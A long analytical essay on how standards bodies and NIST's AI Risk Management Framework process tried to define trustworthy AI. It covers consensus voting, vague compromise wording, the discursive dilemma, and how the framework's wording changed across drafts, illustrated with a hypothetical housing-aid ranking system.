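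Silence can also count as agreement. When a question looks uncontroversial, the secretariat can give the committee four weeks to object and treat the question as approved if no P-member does. This is sensible for routine business, and a single objection forces a vote, but a member without the staff to read every message may miss a question that matters to it. Minutes also become final if nobody comments within four weeks. If they omit an objection by mistake and nobody corrects them in time, the committee might have no official record of it, even though the rules on sustained opposition depend on minuted meetings.

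Abstentions have a similar effect. If 14 of 24 P-members abstain on a draft and no other country votes, 8 votes to 2 are enough to pass it. Reporting this as 80% in favour can obscure the fact that only a third of the committee voted for the draft. Many of the abstaining members may have had no expert to send, or no agreement at home.

The most serious problem for a definition of trustworthy AI is that a committee can end an objection by weakening the text. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* how much depends on the choice of verb. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A draft clause might read "the provider shall give each rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision". If several countries objected that this would be expensive, the working group could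 change "shall" to "should". The countries would then withdraw their objections, but the vendor could follow the standard while sending families only their rank.

The group could instead keep "shall" and add "where appropriate". The clause would still look like a requirement, but two assessors could read the same letter and disagree about whether giving reasons was appropriate. The committee would have reached agreement by giving up wording that was closer to a rigorous definition.

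Outsiders would struggle to tell that this had happened. The Directives bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants from commenting publicly on what others said there. Secretaries must destroy any recording once the minutes are approved. Confidentiality lets delegates change their minds without embarrassment, but it also makes it hard for readers of the published standard to learn who wanted "shall". Comments on zero drafts, by contrast, become part of the public record.

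The rules do not require a committee to weaken a text, since the leadership can record an objection and continue. The leadership may be reluctant to do so if the objectors have enough votes to defeat the draft later. Softer wording can also be right. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds for every sector, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have the general standard specify methods and leave the thresholds to separate standards for each sector. A committee could therefore have a good reason to remove the 70% threshold from a general standard, provided that a later housing standard set a numerical threshold.

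## How people with different values can agree on one text

Under the ISO/IEC rules, countries have to accept a text before it becomes a standard, but their reasons for accepting it can differ. People who disagree about what fairness is can therefore still accept the same clause about it.

Suppose a working group has to write a fairness clause for systems that rank households for housing aid. Its members are a housing manager, a lawyer who defends cities in court, a campaigner from a disability charity and an engineer from the vendor. They all know that 150 households were in danger, and that the city's system put 20 of the 50 disabled households and 70 of the 100 others in its top 200. They could look for a rule that each supports for a different reason, design a document that each can use in their own way, or choose words vague enough for everyone to accept.

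### Different reasons for the same rule

People who want to protect endangered species often disagree about why. Some think humans have duties to nature, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine. They can all support the same law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". The parties agree on a result and on modest reasons for it without settling the deeper theory.

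One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence linking detailed changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

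The housing department did something similar when it required the software to find more households in danger than its caseworkers had, so nobody had to work out how many a good system should find. Sunstein warns that agreements like these can still be bad, and that the commission may have built old prejudices into its guidelines. The caseworker benchmark carries the same risk. If caseworkers often overlooked disabled people, software could do better than the caseworkers and still overlook many of them.

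The working group might agree on this clause: "The share of households in danger that the system finds shall not differ by more than 10 percentage points between disabled applicants and others." The campaigner supports it because she thinks an equal chance of help is a matter of justice. The lawyer wants to avoid discrimination claims, and the manager wants to find the households the software misses. The engineer would rather meet one number than guess at every customer's idea of fairness. The city's system has a gap of 30 points, so any competent assessor would fail it.

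Most documents on trustworthy AI work the other way round. The OECD's governments endorsed fairness in general and left open what it requires of a housing system. Sunstein also describes this pattern, in people who all favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He is more interested in agreement on particular cases, partly because it makes defeat easier to bear. If the campaigner had wanted a limit of 5 points, she would have lost an argument about a number, but nobody would have declared her idea of justice wrong, and she could have tried again at the next revision.

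In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix, who was then coordinating the EU's expert group on AI, and Maas apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about far more capable future systems. Both groups might want researchers to take more care over publishing work that others could misuse. The first might fear that criminals would exploit it, and the second that open development of advanced AI would become dangerous in the long run. Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups push for such policies together without settling whose worry matters more.

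They recommend this approach when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Housing aid meets both conditions, since philosophers probably won't agree on a theory of fairness soon and families need homes this year.

Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because the parties have not worked out where their agreement ends. Suppose the vendor retrains the software, and it still finds 20 of the 50 disabled households but now finds only 45 of the 100 others. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, so the system passes. The lawyer may be content, but the manager now has software that finds 65 households when her caseworkers found 70, and the campaigner has gained nothing for disabled applicants. The four members agreed on the clause only because they all expected the vendor to close the gap by finding more people.

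An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. If the participants had talked for longer, they might have required the system to find at least 60% of the households in danger in each group, a test the retrained software would have failed.

### Different uses for the same form

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, argue that people can cooperate without consensus. Their example is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, which Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment affects evolution. He depended on amateur collectors who enjoyed camping trips, trappers who wanted money and administrators who wanted the university to serve the state.

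Star and Griesemer write that Grinnell's methods emphasised "how, and not what or why". He needed the collectors to record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a standard format, which amateurs could learn to do without studying biology or accepting his theories.

They call a shared thing like this form a boundary object. It has to be flexible enough for each group to use for its own purposes, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The outline of California was another example. Amateurs and conservationists filled it with trails and campsites, while biologists filled it with ecological zones.

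A fairness clause based on this idea might read: "The provider shall complete the form in Annex A for every group of applicants that the buyer names." The form would show how many households in each group lost their homes, and the number and percentage of those households that the system found. The lawyer could use these figures to estimate the risk of a lawsuit, the engineer to look for faults, and the manager to decide which files need a second look. The campaigner could take them to a newspaper.

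Two assessors should fill in this form identically, but they could still disagree about whether the system is fair, because the clause sets no limit on the gap. The choice of columns also favours some concerns over others. A councillor worried about giving aid to families who didn't need it would find nothing about those families in the form.

The AI system can itself be a boundary object. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the same system may be something to engineer, to assess under the law and to manage within an organisation. The requirements can be a specification for one group and a legal obligation for another.

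*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, treats trust as a boundary object that people interpret through four different worldviews. On this view, the lack of an agreed definition of trustworthy AI is not a technical gap. This plausibly explains why people disagree, but it is less clear that the phrase "trustworthy AI" helps them work together. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that many users of her concept focused on flexible interpretation and neglected how people organise their work and information. Grinnell's collectors shared a method as well as a vocabulary, but people who talk about trustworthy AI may share only the phrase, so a form or checklist is a better candidate for a boundary object.

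*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) also warns that the concept has become a catch-all. The paper is about regulatory sandboxes, where technical experts and regulators work on an AI system together. It recommends separate tools for negotiating what a shared object means before that meaning is settled. The working group could use a trial version of its form this way. If members filled it in with the city's records, they might find that the manager counts families in temporary accommodation as having lost their homes, while the engineer does not.

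### Words that everyone can live with

If the group cannot agree on a number or a form, it could write: "The provider shall take appropriate measures to avoid unfair differences between groups of applicants." The campaigner can tell her charity that a 30-point gap is obviously unfair. The engineer can tell his company that promising to work on the gap is an appropriate measure. Each may know how the other reads the clause and prefer not to raise it. Unlike careless drafting, this vagueness is deliberate, because the group could have written a clearer clause but would not have agreed on it.

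Legislators do this too. Sunstein writes that they have often managed to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", which left other people to decide what those words required. In the housing case, that decision would fall to an assessor, a city official or a judge. Leaving it to them can be sensible, because they will know more about the particular system than the drafters did. However, the campaigner took part in the working group and may not be included when an assessor decides what "appropriate" means.

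International negotiators also make controversial provisions vague, or add options and caveats. According to Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), governments might respond by making some effort on every provision, as the negotiators hope, or by concentrating on the firmly worded tasks and neglecting the rest. Similarly, if a standard set a numerical target for accuracy but required only "appropriate measures" on fairness, a vendor's engineers would probably spend most of their time on accuracy.

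Kassab found in *Agree to Disagree?* that vagueness in environmental agreements reduced countries' incentives to ratify them. This suggests that wording which helps a text get through negotiations can make it less attractive to join afterwards. Ratifying vague agreements was also associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions, but the vagueness may not have caused them. Linos and Pegram point out that states often reserve flexible language for controversial provisions. Governments might have neglected those provisions even if the wording had been firm.

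Stix and Maas think a badly drafted incompletely theorized agreement can have the same result. The parties might settle for "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when they could have agreed on a certification scheme with specific safety tests. They would then find it harder to discuss their differences openly, without gaining a practical policy.

### When majorities contradict each other

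A group that agrees on a definition may still be unable to apply it. Suppose a committee of three decides that a system is trustworthy if and only if it is both valid and fair. The members all apply this definition correctly, but they judge a housing system differently.

| | Valid? | Fair? | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
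| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although every member is consistent, the committee as a whole finds the system valid and fair but not trustworthy, which contradicts its own definition. This happens because A and B form the majority on validity, A and C on fairness, and only A belongs to both. All three members require both characteristics, so they don't disagree about how much weight each deserves.

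List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had noticed a similar problem in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. They called it the doctrinal paradox, which Mongin (2012) treats as distinct from the discursive dilemma.

Adding characteristics can make the contradiction more extreme. Suppose seven people each consider a system trustworthy only if it has all seven of NIST's characteristics, and each thinks it lacks a different one. The system passes on every characteristic by six votes to one, even though all seven people think it is untrustworthy.

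Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever views the members hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every question the same way, so that the result on each depends only on the members' answers to it.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of verdicts, including everything that follows from them.

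A committee can escape the dilemma by giving up one of these conditions.

| Escape | Verdict on the housing system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on validity and fairness, and deduce the rest | Trustworthy | Overrules two of the three members on the conclusion |
| Vote only on trustworthiness | Not trustworthy | The committee has no reason that a majority supports |
| Let one person decide | Whatever that person thinks | Members no longer have an equal say |
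| Talk until the members' views line up | Depends on who changes their mind | It may never happen |
| Require more than two-thirds on every question | None | Questions can stay undecided |
| Publish the contradictory majorities | Valid and fair, but not trustworthy | Nobody can act on the result |

Voting only on trustworthiness would frustrate the vendor. If the vendor asked what to fix, one majority would say the system was valid, and a different majority would say it was fair. Voting on validity and fairness separately avoids this problem, but List and Pettit note that people can disagree about which questions should come first. Someone who is sure that the system should not be trusted might therefore reconsider whether it is fair.

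Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce unanimity. Suppose C, who already thinks the system is invalid, becomes convinced that it is also unfair. The majorities then find it valid, unfair and not trustworthy, which is consistent and matches B's opinion. With an odd number of members, majority voting gives consistent results whenever the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. The member in the middle is then always in the majority. Here the order A, B, C works, but no order would have worked before C's change of mind.

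The two-thirds rule follows from counting votes. If a committee has 24 members, and "valid", "fair" and "not trustworthy" each get at least 17 votes, then at most 7 members reject each statement and at most 21 reject at least one. At least three members would have to contradict themselves by accepting all three, so consistent members cannot produce this result. With 16 votes for each statement, a different 8 members could reject each one and all 24 could be consistent, so exactly two-thirds is not enough. The threshold also rises with the number of questions. With seven characteristics and an overall verdict, it must exceed seven-eighths, and a committee that needed that much support might rarely decide anything.

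The same problem can arise when a committee drafts a standard. If the committee settled each clause by majority vote, most members could still dislike the complete text. They would discover this in a ballot on the full draft, but by then they might have spent years on the clauses.

### Whether vague agreement hides conflict

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them very similar. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against celebrating this as consensus. He argued that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hide political and ethical conflict that emerges only when people try to apply them. People can support a principle without supporting the detailed rules derived from it. Everyone in the working group could favour fairness, for example, and still have no reason to accept a limit of 10 percentage points.

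Mittelstadt points out that developers lose nothing by signing a vague code but can improve their reputation, and that self-regulation gives policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Broader research on professional codes found that they affected behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

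Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) make a related criticism in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*. They argue that the EU expert group's guidelines leave the phrase "trustworthy AI" open so that people with different aims can unite behind it. They don't think the exercise was pointless, but they think the resulting unity puts ethics below industry's interests.

Defenders of shared principles can reply that a common vocabulary makes later disagreements more precise. Mittelstadt accepts that this happened in medicine, where four broad principles gave doctors and policymakers a common language for identifying ethical problems. In the housing case, the campaigner might call the system unfair while the engineer calls it fair. If both had learned to distinguish the share of households in danger that the system finds from the share of its flags that are correct, they might realise that they were judging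 it by different measures, though they could still disagree about which matters more.

The dispute over COMPAS became clearer in this way once researchers had separated and defined the two sides' measures of fairness. Both sides had used words like "bias" from the start, but sharing those words had not helped. The reply is therefore a good defence of precise forms and of glossaries such as NIST's, but a much weaker defence of a clause about "appropriate measures".

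Medicine also had advantages that AI development lacks. Mittelstadt notes that doctors broadly share the aim of improving their patients' health, and that ethics committees, licensing boards and courts apply medical standards to real cases and can punish people who break them. The housing vendor answers to its shareholders, and the families it ranks are not its customers. Since he wrote, the EU has passed the AI Act, so regulators and courts there will be able to do some of this for AI. That weakens his criticism in Europe, but it doesn't make vague clauses clearer.

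Mittelstadt does not want the disagreements to disappear, because he thinks they show that people are taking ethics seriously. He recommends studying real systems case by case and building precedents. The working group could start by adding an example to its vague clause that states whether a gap between 40% and 70% in a system like the city's counts as unfair. People who cannot define "unfair" may still agree about one case and then, as Sunstein suggests, reason from it to harder ones. If the members could not agree on that example, they would at least learn before publication that they were using the word to cover up a dispute.

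## How NIST built its framework through consultation

When NIST began work on the AI RMF in 2021, it intended to provide agreed definitions of trust and trustworthiness. The framework it published 18 months later instead lists characteristics of trustworthy AI. In between, NIST held workshops, asked for written comments four times and, by its own count, worked with more than 240 organisations. The drafts and comments are public, so anyone can follow how the wording changed and, in a few places, reasonably guess why.

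NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a timeline that the agency has since updated, sets out the steps.

| Date | Step | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Request for information | 3 weeks, as first announced |
| October 2021 | Workshop on the responses | None |
| December 2021 | Concept paper | About 6 weeks |
| March 2022 | First draft, with a workshop the same month | About 6 weeks |
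| August 2022 | Second draft, with a workshop in October | 6 weeks |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 | None |

### A workshop with no definition to start from

In March 2021, four months before the request for information, the National Academies held the NIST-sponsored workshop on AI trustworthiness. The planning committee's task was to clarify the concept by exploring the attributes a trustworthy system might have, and it did not begin with a definition. Elham Tabassi of NIST told participants that the agency wanted to turn general ethical principles into specific engineering requirements and develop a vocabulary that people from different fields could share.

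The speakers disagreed about where to look for trustworthiness. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University said that trust arises from how people use a technical product in a particular setting, not from the product itself. In his example, a school district may buy essay-marking software because it is accurate, but trustworthiness matters most when someone disputes a mark. The whole arrangement, including the teachers and the school board, then has to be fair. Hirsch wanted designers to expect such disputes, tell people that software is involved, explain the individual result and provide an established way to appeal.

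On this view, two cities could buy the same housing software and only one of them would have a trustworthy system, because the other had no appeals process. An assessor who tested the software in the vendor's office would miss the difference.

Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University took almost the opposite approach, calling trustworthiness a vague concept for engineers and proposing to separate people's subjective trust from whether a system behaves as intended. For example, a hospital's engineers could alter the data in various ways, see which changes make a diagnostic tool perform worse, and estimate how often those changes will occur in practice. Doctors would then know when they can use the tool.

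Saria's method comes much closer to a rigorous definition, because two teams that ran the same tests should get similar results. But someone has to decide what the system is intended to do before the tests begin. Engineers could measure how the housing ranking changes when they slightly alter each family's recorded income, but the test would not show whether income should affect the ranking at all.

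Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google said that asking people is the easiest way to assess trustworthiness, but that it is hard to know whom to ask. One of her examples shows the danger of relying on their answers. Developers often train models to recognise serious skin lesions using images of patients who have already had surgery, and the models learn to look for the scars. A doctor who had seen only good test results might trust such a model, although a patient who still needed surgery would have good reason not to.

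Another speaker, Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research, explained why engineers cannot write a complete specification for a system that learns from data. They can describe reasonably well what ordinary software should do, but nobody can list the acceptable outputs of a learning system for every possible input. He suggested checking more limited conditions, such as whether a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A list of characteristics is attractive because it also lets people test parts of what they want without describing all of it.

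The workshop ended without a definition, but the planning committee set out four themes it supported: a broader idea of measurement, independent oversight, continued testing after release and designs that allow for failure. Committee member Jeannette Wing accepted that many attributes of trustworthiness may be hard to measure formally, but thought researchers should still try to develop metrics for as many as possible.

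### The promise of agreed definitions

Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework with the public and private sectors. In its request for information, published in the Federal Register (2021), NIST wrote that defining trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways remains a work in progress". It also listed eight attributes that the framework should have, one of which was to establish "agreed-upon definitions, including that of trust and trustworthiness".

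NIST's request already listed characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and the principles of transparency, fairness and accountability. It asked how organisations define and manage them, and whether any important ones were missing. Respondents could write about any relevant topic, so they could argue for ISO/IEC's approach of starting from stakeholders' expectations. But the questions made it easier to suggest additions to the list than to object to having one.

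NIST received 106 responses and summarised them before the October workshop. The first theme in the summary was the need for common terminology. This supported NIST's plan, but respondents who wanted common terms, such as a single definition of fairness, could still have disagreed about what those terms should mean.

After the workshop, NIST (2021) published a concept paper that incorporated the responses and the discussion, and asked for comments on the paper too. NIST then based the first draft of the framework on this paper.

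NIST weakened this promise in the March 2022 draft. It wrote that the framework should "offer" terminology and definitions for AI risk, and it removed "agreed-upon" and the mention of trust and trustworthiness from the list of attributes. It also planned an online collection of terms that would record how different stakeholders use them. NIST gave no reason for the change in wording. The responses may have persuaded the agency that agreement was out of reach, or it may have decided that a guide to managing risk did not need agreed definitions.

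The March draft also warned against using the framework "in any way to certify an AI system". Certification needs criteria that a system either meets or fails, so once NIST had ruled out that use, it had much less reason to write a rigorous definition.

### From three classes to one list

The list of properties changed at every stage between the request for information and the final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023).

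| Text | How NIST sorted the properties | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, July 2021 | Characteristics and principles | Characteristics: accuracy; explainability and interpretability; reliability; privacy; robustness; safety; security (resilience); mitigation of harmful bias and harmful uses. Principles: transparency; fairness; accountability |
| First draft, March 2022 | Three classes | Technical characteristics: accuracy; reliability; robustness; resilience or security. Socio-technical characteristics: explainability; interpretability; privacy; safety; managing bias. Guiding principles: fairness; accountability; transparency |
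| Second draft, August 2022 | One list | Valid and reliable; safe; fair, with bias managed; secure and resilient; transparent and accountable; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | One list | The same seven headings, with fairness moved from third place to last and "bias" narrowed to "harmful bias" |

In the March draft, NIST described technical characteristics as factors that designers and developers control directly and may be able to measure with standard criteria. Socio-technical characteristics concerned how people use and perceive a system. They required human judgement, and no automated process could yet measure them. The guiding principles were broader social norms, which NIST thought policymakers could turn into more specific requirements.

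If this division had worked, assessors could have run the technical tests first and argued about the rest afterwards. But NIST also wrote in the March draft that the acceptable threshold for accuracy is "highly context-dependent". Assessors can use a technical test to count the 60 households that the housing system missed, but they can't use it to decide whether 60 is too many. Safety was also hard to place. NIST called it socio-technical, although the practical methods it mentioned, such as simulation, monitoring and a quick way to shut a system down, are largely engineering.

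NIST dropped the three classes in August. In its March draft, it had said that people must use judgement to choose metrics and thresholds for the socio-technical characteristics, and it now said this about all the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST therefore gave up the idea that part of trustworthiness could be left to engineers, which brought it closer to Hirsch's position than to Saria's.

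FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* reported that NIST had simplified the characteristics. Seven headings replaced 12 separate entries, but five of the headings combined two properties, which can hide a failure in one of them. For example, the city could publish everything about how its software works and still have nobody who answers for mistakes, so the system would be transparent but not accountable. An assessor who gave that heading a single mark would have to decide how the mark should reflect the lack of accountability.

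NIST also made a subtler change. In March, it wrote that certain key characteristics "support trustworthiness", so there might be more to trustworthiness than those characteristics. In August, it wrote that trustworthy AI "is" valid and reliable, safe and so on, which reads like a definition. But in the preceding sentence, NIST still acknowledged that views differ about what makes AI trustworthy.

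### New meanings for the same words

NIST also redefined some of the words that stayed on the list. In the March draft, a model was reliable if it consistently gave the same results, within acceptable statistical error. In August, NIST replaced this with the ISO/IEC definition, under which a reliable item performs as required without failure.

The first definition would have settled the dispute between the city's two assessors, because the housing system gives the same file the same score every time. The second definition, from August, is closer to what buyers usually want from a reliable product, but it leaves the dispute open and makes the text less rigorous.

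The new definition of accuracy was a clearer improvement. In March, NIST defined it by how well a model captures a relationship in its training data. If the vendor trained its software on records from a year of low rents, the software might capture that year's patterns very well and then miss many families after rents rose. The August definition, also from ISO/IEC, is based on how close results are to the true values, so the missed families would count against the system.

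NIST also widened its definition of AI. The March draft covered "algorithmic processes that learn from data". The August draft, drawing on the OECD and ISO/IEC, covered systems that produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people. The first definition would have excluded a program that ranked families with a fixed points formula, because it learns nothing, but the second would arguably include it. The ranking affects a family in much the same way whether a committee wrote the formula or a program learned it from data.

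NIST had asked commenters on the March draft whether it was in line with standards from bodies such as IEEE and SC 42, so their comments may have led to the new definitions. But ISO/IEC also published its vocabulary of trustworthiness in 2022, and NIST's staff may have adopted it on their own.

### Matching comments to changes

Commenters had asked for several of the August changes. Avanade, an IT consultancy, put notes in the margins of both drafts. Readers can compare four of its notes on the March draft with the text that followed.

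| Avanade's comment in spring 2022 | NIST's text in August 2022 |
|---|---|
| Security, which prevents attacks, is different from resilience, which keeps a system working after one | "Resilience or ML security" became "secure and resilient" |
| Trustworthiness and risk are not simply the inverse of each other | NIST dropped that claim and wrote that improving trustworthiness can help to reduce risk |
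| Operators and evaluators should not be in the same group of stakeholders | NIST replaced its groups with roles adapted from the OECD |
| Privacy is an outcome, not a characteristic | Privacy stayed on the list, now as "privacy-enhanced" |

The second comment was partly mistaken. Avanade argued that a company could increase trust in a system just by communicating better, without reducing the risk. Better communication can increase trust, but it does not make a system more trustworthy. Avanade argued more convincingly that people should demand more trustworthiness from driverless vehicles because they carry more inherent risk than many products. Either way, NIST was right to drop the claim.

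These matches do not prove that Avanade caused the changes. Other commenters may have made the same points, and NIST's staff may have noticed the problems themselves. NIST published the comments, but in the August draft it credited "constructive feedback" only in general terms, so readers cannot tell which request led to which change.

It is also unclear whether consultation led NIST to remove the three classes. In September 2022, UC Berkeley sent a letter praising NIST for ending the "confusing split" between technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and principles. The letter shows that at least one group disliked the classes, but it came after the change and so could not have caused it. A comment on the March draft asking NIST to abolish the classes would be better evidence, but Avanade's detailed notes on that draft contain no such request.

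UC Berkeley criticised part of the August draft. NIST had narrowed a passage about measuring the risks an organisation had identified, so that it covered only the most significant ones. UC Berkeley warned in its letter that organisations might then ignore smaller risks that would be cheap to fix.

GovAI, a research nonprofit based in Oxford, had asked for larger changes to the March draft. It wanted more emphasis on unlikely but catastrophic risks to society, and proposed adding "Misuse/Abuse" to the socio-technical characteristics and alignment with human values to the guiding principles. In the March draft, NIST had written only that some systems might pose unacceptable risks and perhaps should not exist. In the corresponding passage in August, it wrote that when a system presents catastrophic risks, developers should safely stop work until they can reduce those risks sufficiently.

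Neither of GovAI's proposed additions appeared on the August list. By then, the two classes it wanted to add them to no longer existed. GovAI had in effect asked NIST to restore harm from misuse, which NIST had included among the characteristics in its request for information but left out of the March list.

### Changes after the last comment period

NIST (2022) invited comments on the August draft until 29 September and held a final workshop in October, about three months before publication.

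In this round, Avanade objected to three of the new headings. It wrote that "bias is managed" describes something people do, not a characteristic of a system, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan. It also argued that "accountable" does not describe an AI system, because only people and organisations can face blame or penalties. Ryan makes a similar argument against the phrase "trustworthy AI", though Avanade reached it by trying to make sense of NIST's list.

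NIST kept all three terms in version 1.0 but changed "bias" to "harmful bias". The change was sensible, since NIST itself accepted that bias is not always negative. The request for information and the introduction to the March draft had already referred to harmful bias. Avanade had asked in the spring what sort of bias NIST meant, but Amazon Web Services and other organisations also proposed changes to the August draft, so crediting any one of them would be risky.

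NIST also changed some sentences about how the characteristics relate to each other. In August it had written that trade-offs are "always" involved, but in the final version it changed this to "usually", which is more accurate because making a system more secure does not have to make it less fair.

In August, NIST had also written that trustworthiness is "greater than the sum of its parts". The final text instead describes it as only as strong as its weakest characteristic. Suppose the city's housing department adds a good appeals process but still gives rejected families no reasons. Under the August wording, the department could argue that the arrangement as a whole is better than its parts suggest. The final wording makes it much harder to excuse the missing reasons.

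This was probably the most important change to the account of trustworthiness after August, and NIST did not publish another draft for comment. Commenters may have asked for the change, or the staff may have settled on it after the October workshop. Another round of consultation would have delayed the framework, but without one, people who helped develop the text may not have seen, let alone approved, some of its central wording.

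### A glossary that does not choose

In 2023, NIST published a glossary of trustworthy AI. For many terms, it records several meanings from different sources without choosing one. This fits the drafts' plan to show how different stakeholders use the words, but it is far from the "agreed-upon definitions" of 2021.

Listing several definitions of a term in the glossary makes sense because engineers, lawyers and statisticians had established meanings for many of these words long before NIST started its framework. If NIST had chosen the engineers' meaning of "bias", lawyers would have kept using their own, and some readers would have wrongly assumed that everyone now meant the same thing. When the glossary lists several definitions, readers can see that they need to check which one a writer means.

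The glossary could have helped the city's two assessors at the start of their dispute. By comparing meanings, they might have realised within minutes that they were using "reliable" in different senses, and asked the city which it wanted. They could not have used the glossary to make that choice for the city or to prove each other wrong.

A buyer who needs one meaning can use the AI RMF, which gives a single definition for terms such as "reliability". NIST therefore has two kinds of text, one that defines terms for managing risk and one that records how people use them. A contract should specify which one it relies on, because "reliable, as defined by NIST" could lead to the same argument the city had at the beginning.

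The respondents who asked for common terminology in 2021 got a common place to look up terms, but they still had to agree on the meanings of many terms themselves.

### An instruction from the White House

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction did not come from NIST's own rounds of comments, though at least two of these topics had come up in those comments.

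In its 2021 request for information, NIST asked how organisations take inclusiveness into account when they design and use AI, and how this might reduce harm to individuals and groups. In August 2022, the agency invited outside guidance on diversity, equity and inclusiveness in the teams that produce AI.

NIST gave the environment more prominence as it drafted the framework. In March 2022, it said AI risks could affect people, communities, organisations and systems. Avanade commented that AI also uses a lot of energy and needs hardware made from materials whose extraction damages the environment. In August, NIST added "the environment, and the planet" to its list of what AI can harm. Avanade had wanted NIST to treat these effects as known harms rather than risks, so it got at most part of what it asked for. Because climate change is only one kind of environmental harm, NIST could remove references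 to it and still keep that phrase.

Supporters of the instruction could argue that a government should be able to change the priorities of its own agency, and NIST belongs to the executive branch. The president is elected, unlike the 240 organisations that contributed to the framework, and people with the time to comment on a technical draft are not a representative sample of the public.

NIST calls the AI RMF a "consensus resource", which readers could take to mean that the contributors were broadly willing to accept its contents. If the White House can have topics removed without the contributors' agreement, that description fits the original process better than the edited text. The next administration could also restore the topics. A company that wants a stable definition of trustworthy AI might reasonably worry about such changes, whichever topics it prefers.

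The instruction may matter less to the definition than it first appears. None of the three topics the White House named is one of the seven headings, and fairness is not among those topics. The city could still measure the gap between disabled applicants and everyone else, and ask the vendor to close it. But a revised framework might offer less advice about who should be on the team that does this work.

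NIST still publishes the comments on the earlier drafts. This is one lasting benefit of its method, because anyone can compare a revised text with what people said in 2021 and 2022 and see what the government removed, even if they could not prevent the change.

### Consultation in 2026

The Action Plan also gave NIST new subjects to consult on. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the plan prompted a workshop on 14 May 2026, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. They discussed what to do when an AI system is attacked or causes harm through misuse, a malfunction or an unintended action.

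At the workshop in March 2021, Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that technical specifications might never capture all of trustworthiness. Patients trust doctors partly because there are ways to report errors and malpractice, and he thought a similar system could help oversee AI. Five years later, NIST was asking participants how organisations monitor incidents, collect evidence and share information.

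This approach avoids some of the arguments over definitions. The housing manager and the disability charity may never agree on what makes the ranking fair, but they can probably agree that losing 300 applications is an incident that someone should investigate. Agreement would be harder if the software worked as designed and still overlooked disabled applicants, because the charity might report an incident while the vendor sees a known limitation.

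NIST published the workshop report in November. It presents stakeholders' views and key findings, and identifies further work, including an update to NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and a clearer division of responsibility between the developers, deployers and users of AI models. As in 2021, the number of participants does little to show how far they agreed.

The agency is also still trying to establish shared vocabulary, at least for narrower subjects. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against AI agents, which are systems that can act on a user's behalf, and on ways to limit the damage. The report defines the field's terms and includes a glossary. NIST reviewed the research literature, talked to experts and invited public comments until 18 December, with the aim of "establishing a common language".

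Consultation has a better chance of producing agreement on the names of attacks than it did on trustworthiness. Security specialists may disagree about what to call an attack, but they generally want to stop it, and a shared name makes their work easier. A vendor and a rejected family have much less in common when they argue about the word "fair".

NIST is also consulting on the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The diagram accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions as the AI RMF: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST uses these headings to organise risk management, from assigning responsibility to identifying, measuring and dealing with particular risks.

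The change from 1.0 to 2.0 indicates a major revision. NIST explained in the August 2022 draft that it would change the first number only for major revisions and use the second for minor ones. A city that writes "the NIST framework" into a purchase contract could therefore argue with its vendor about which edition applies. The city would do better to name version 1.0, or to wait for the final version of 2.0 and read it before asking anyone to follow it.

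## How European standards turn trustworthiness into legal requirements

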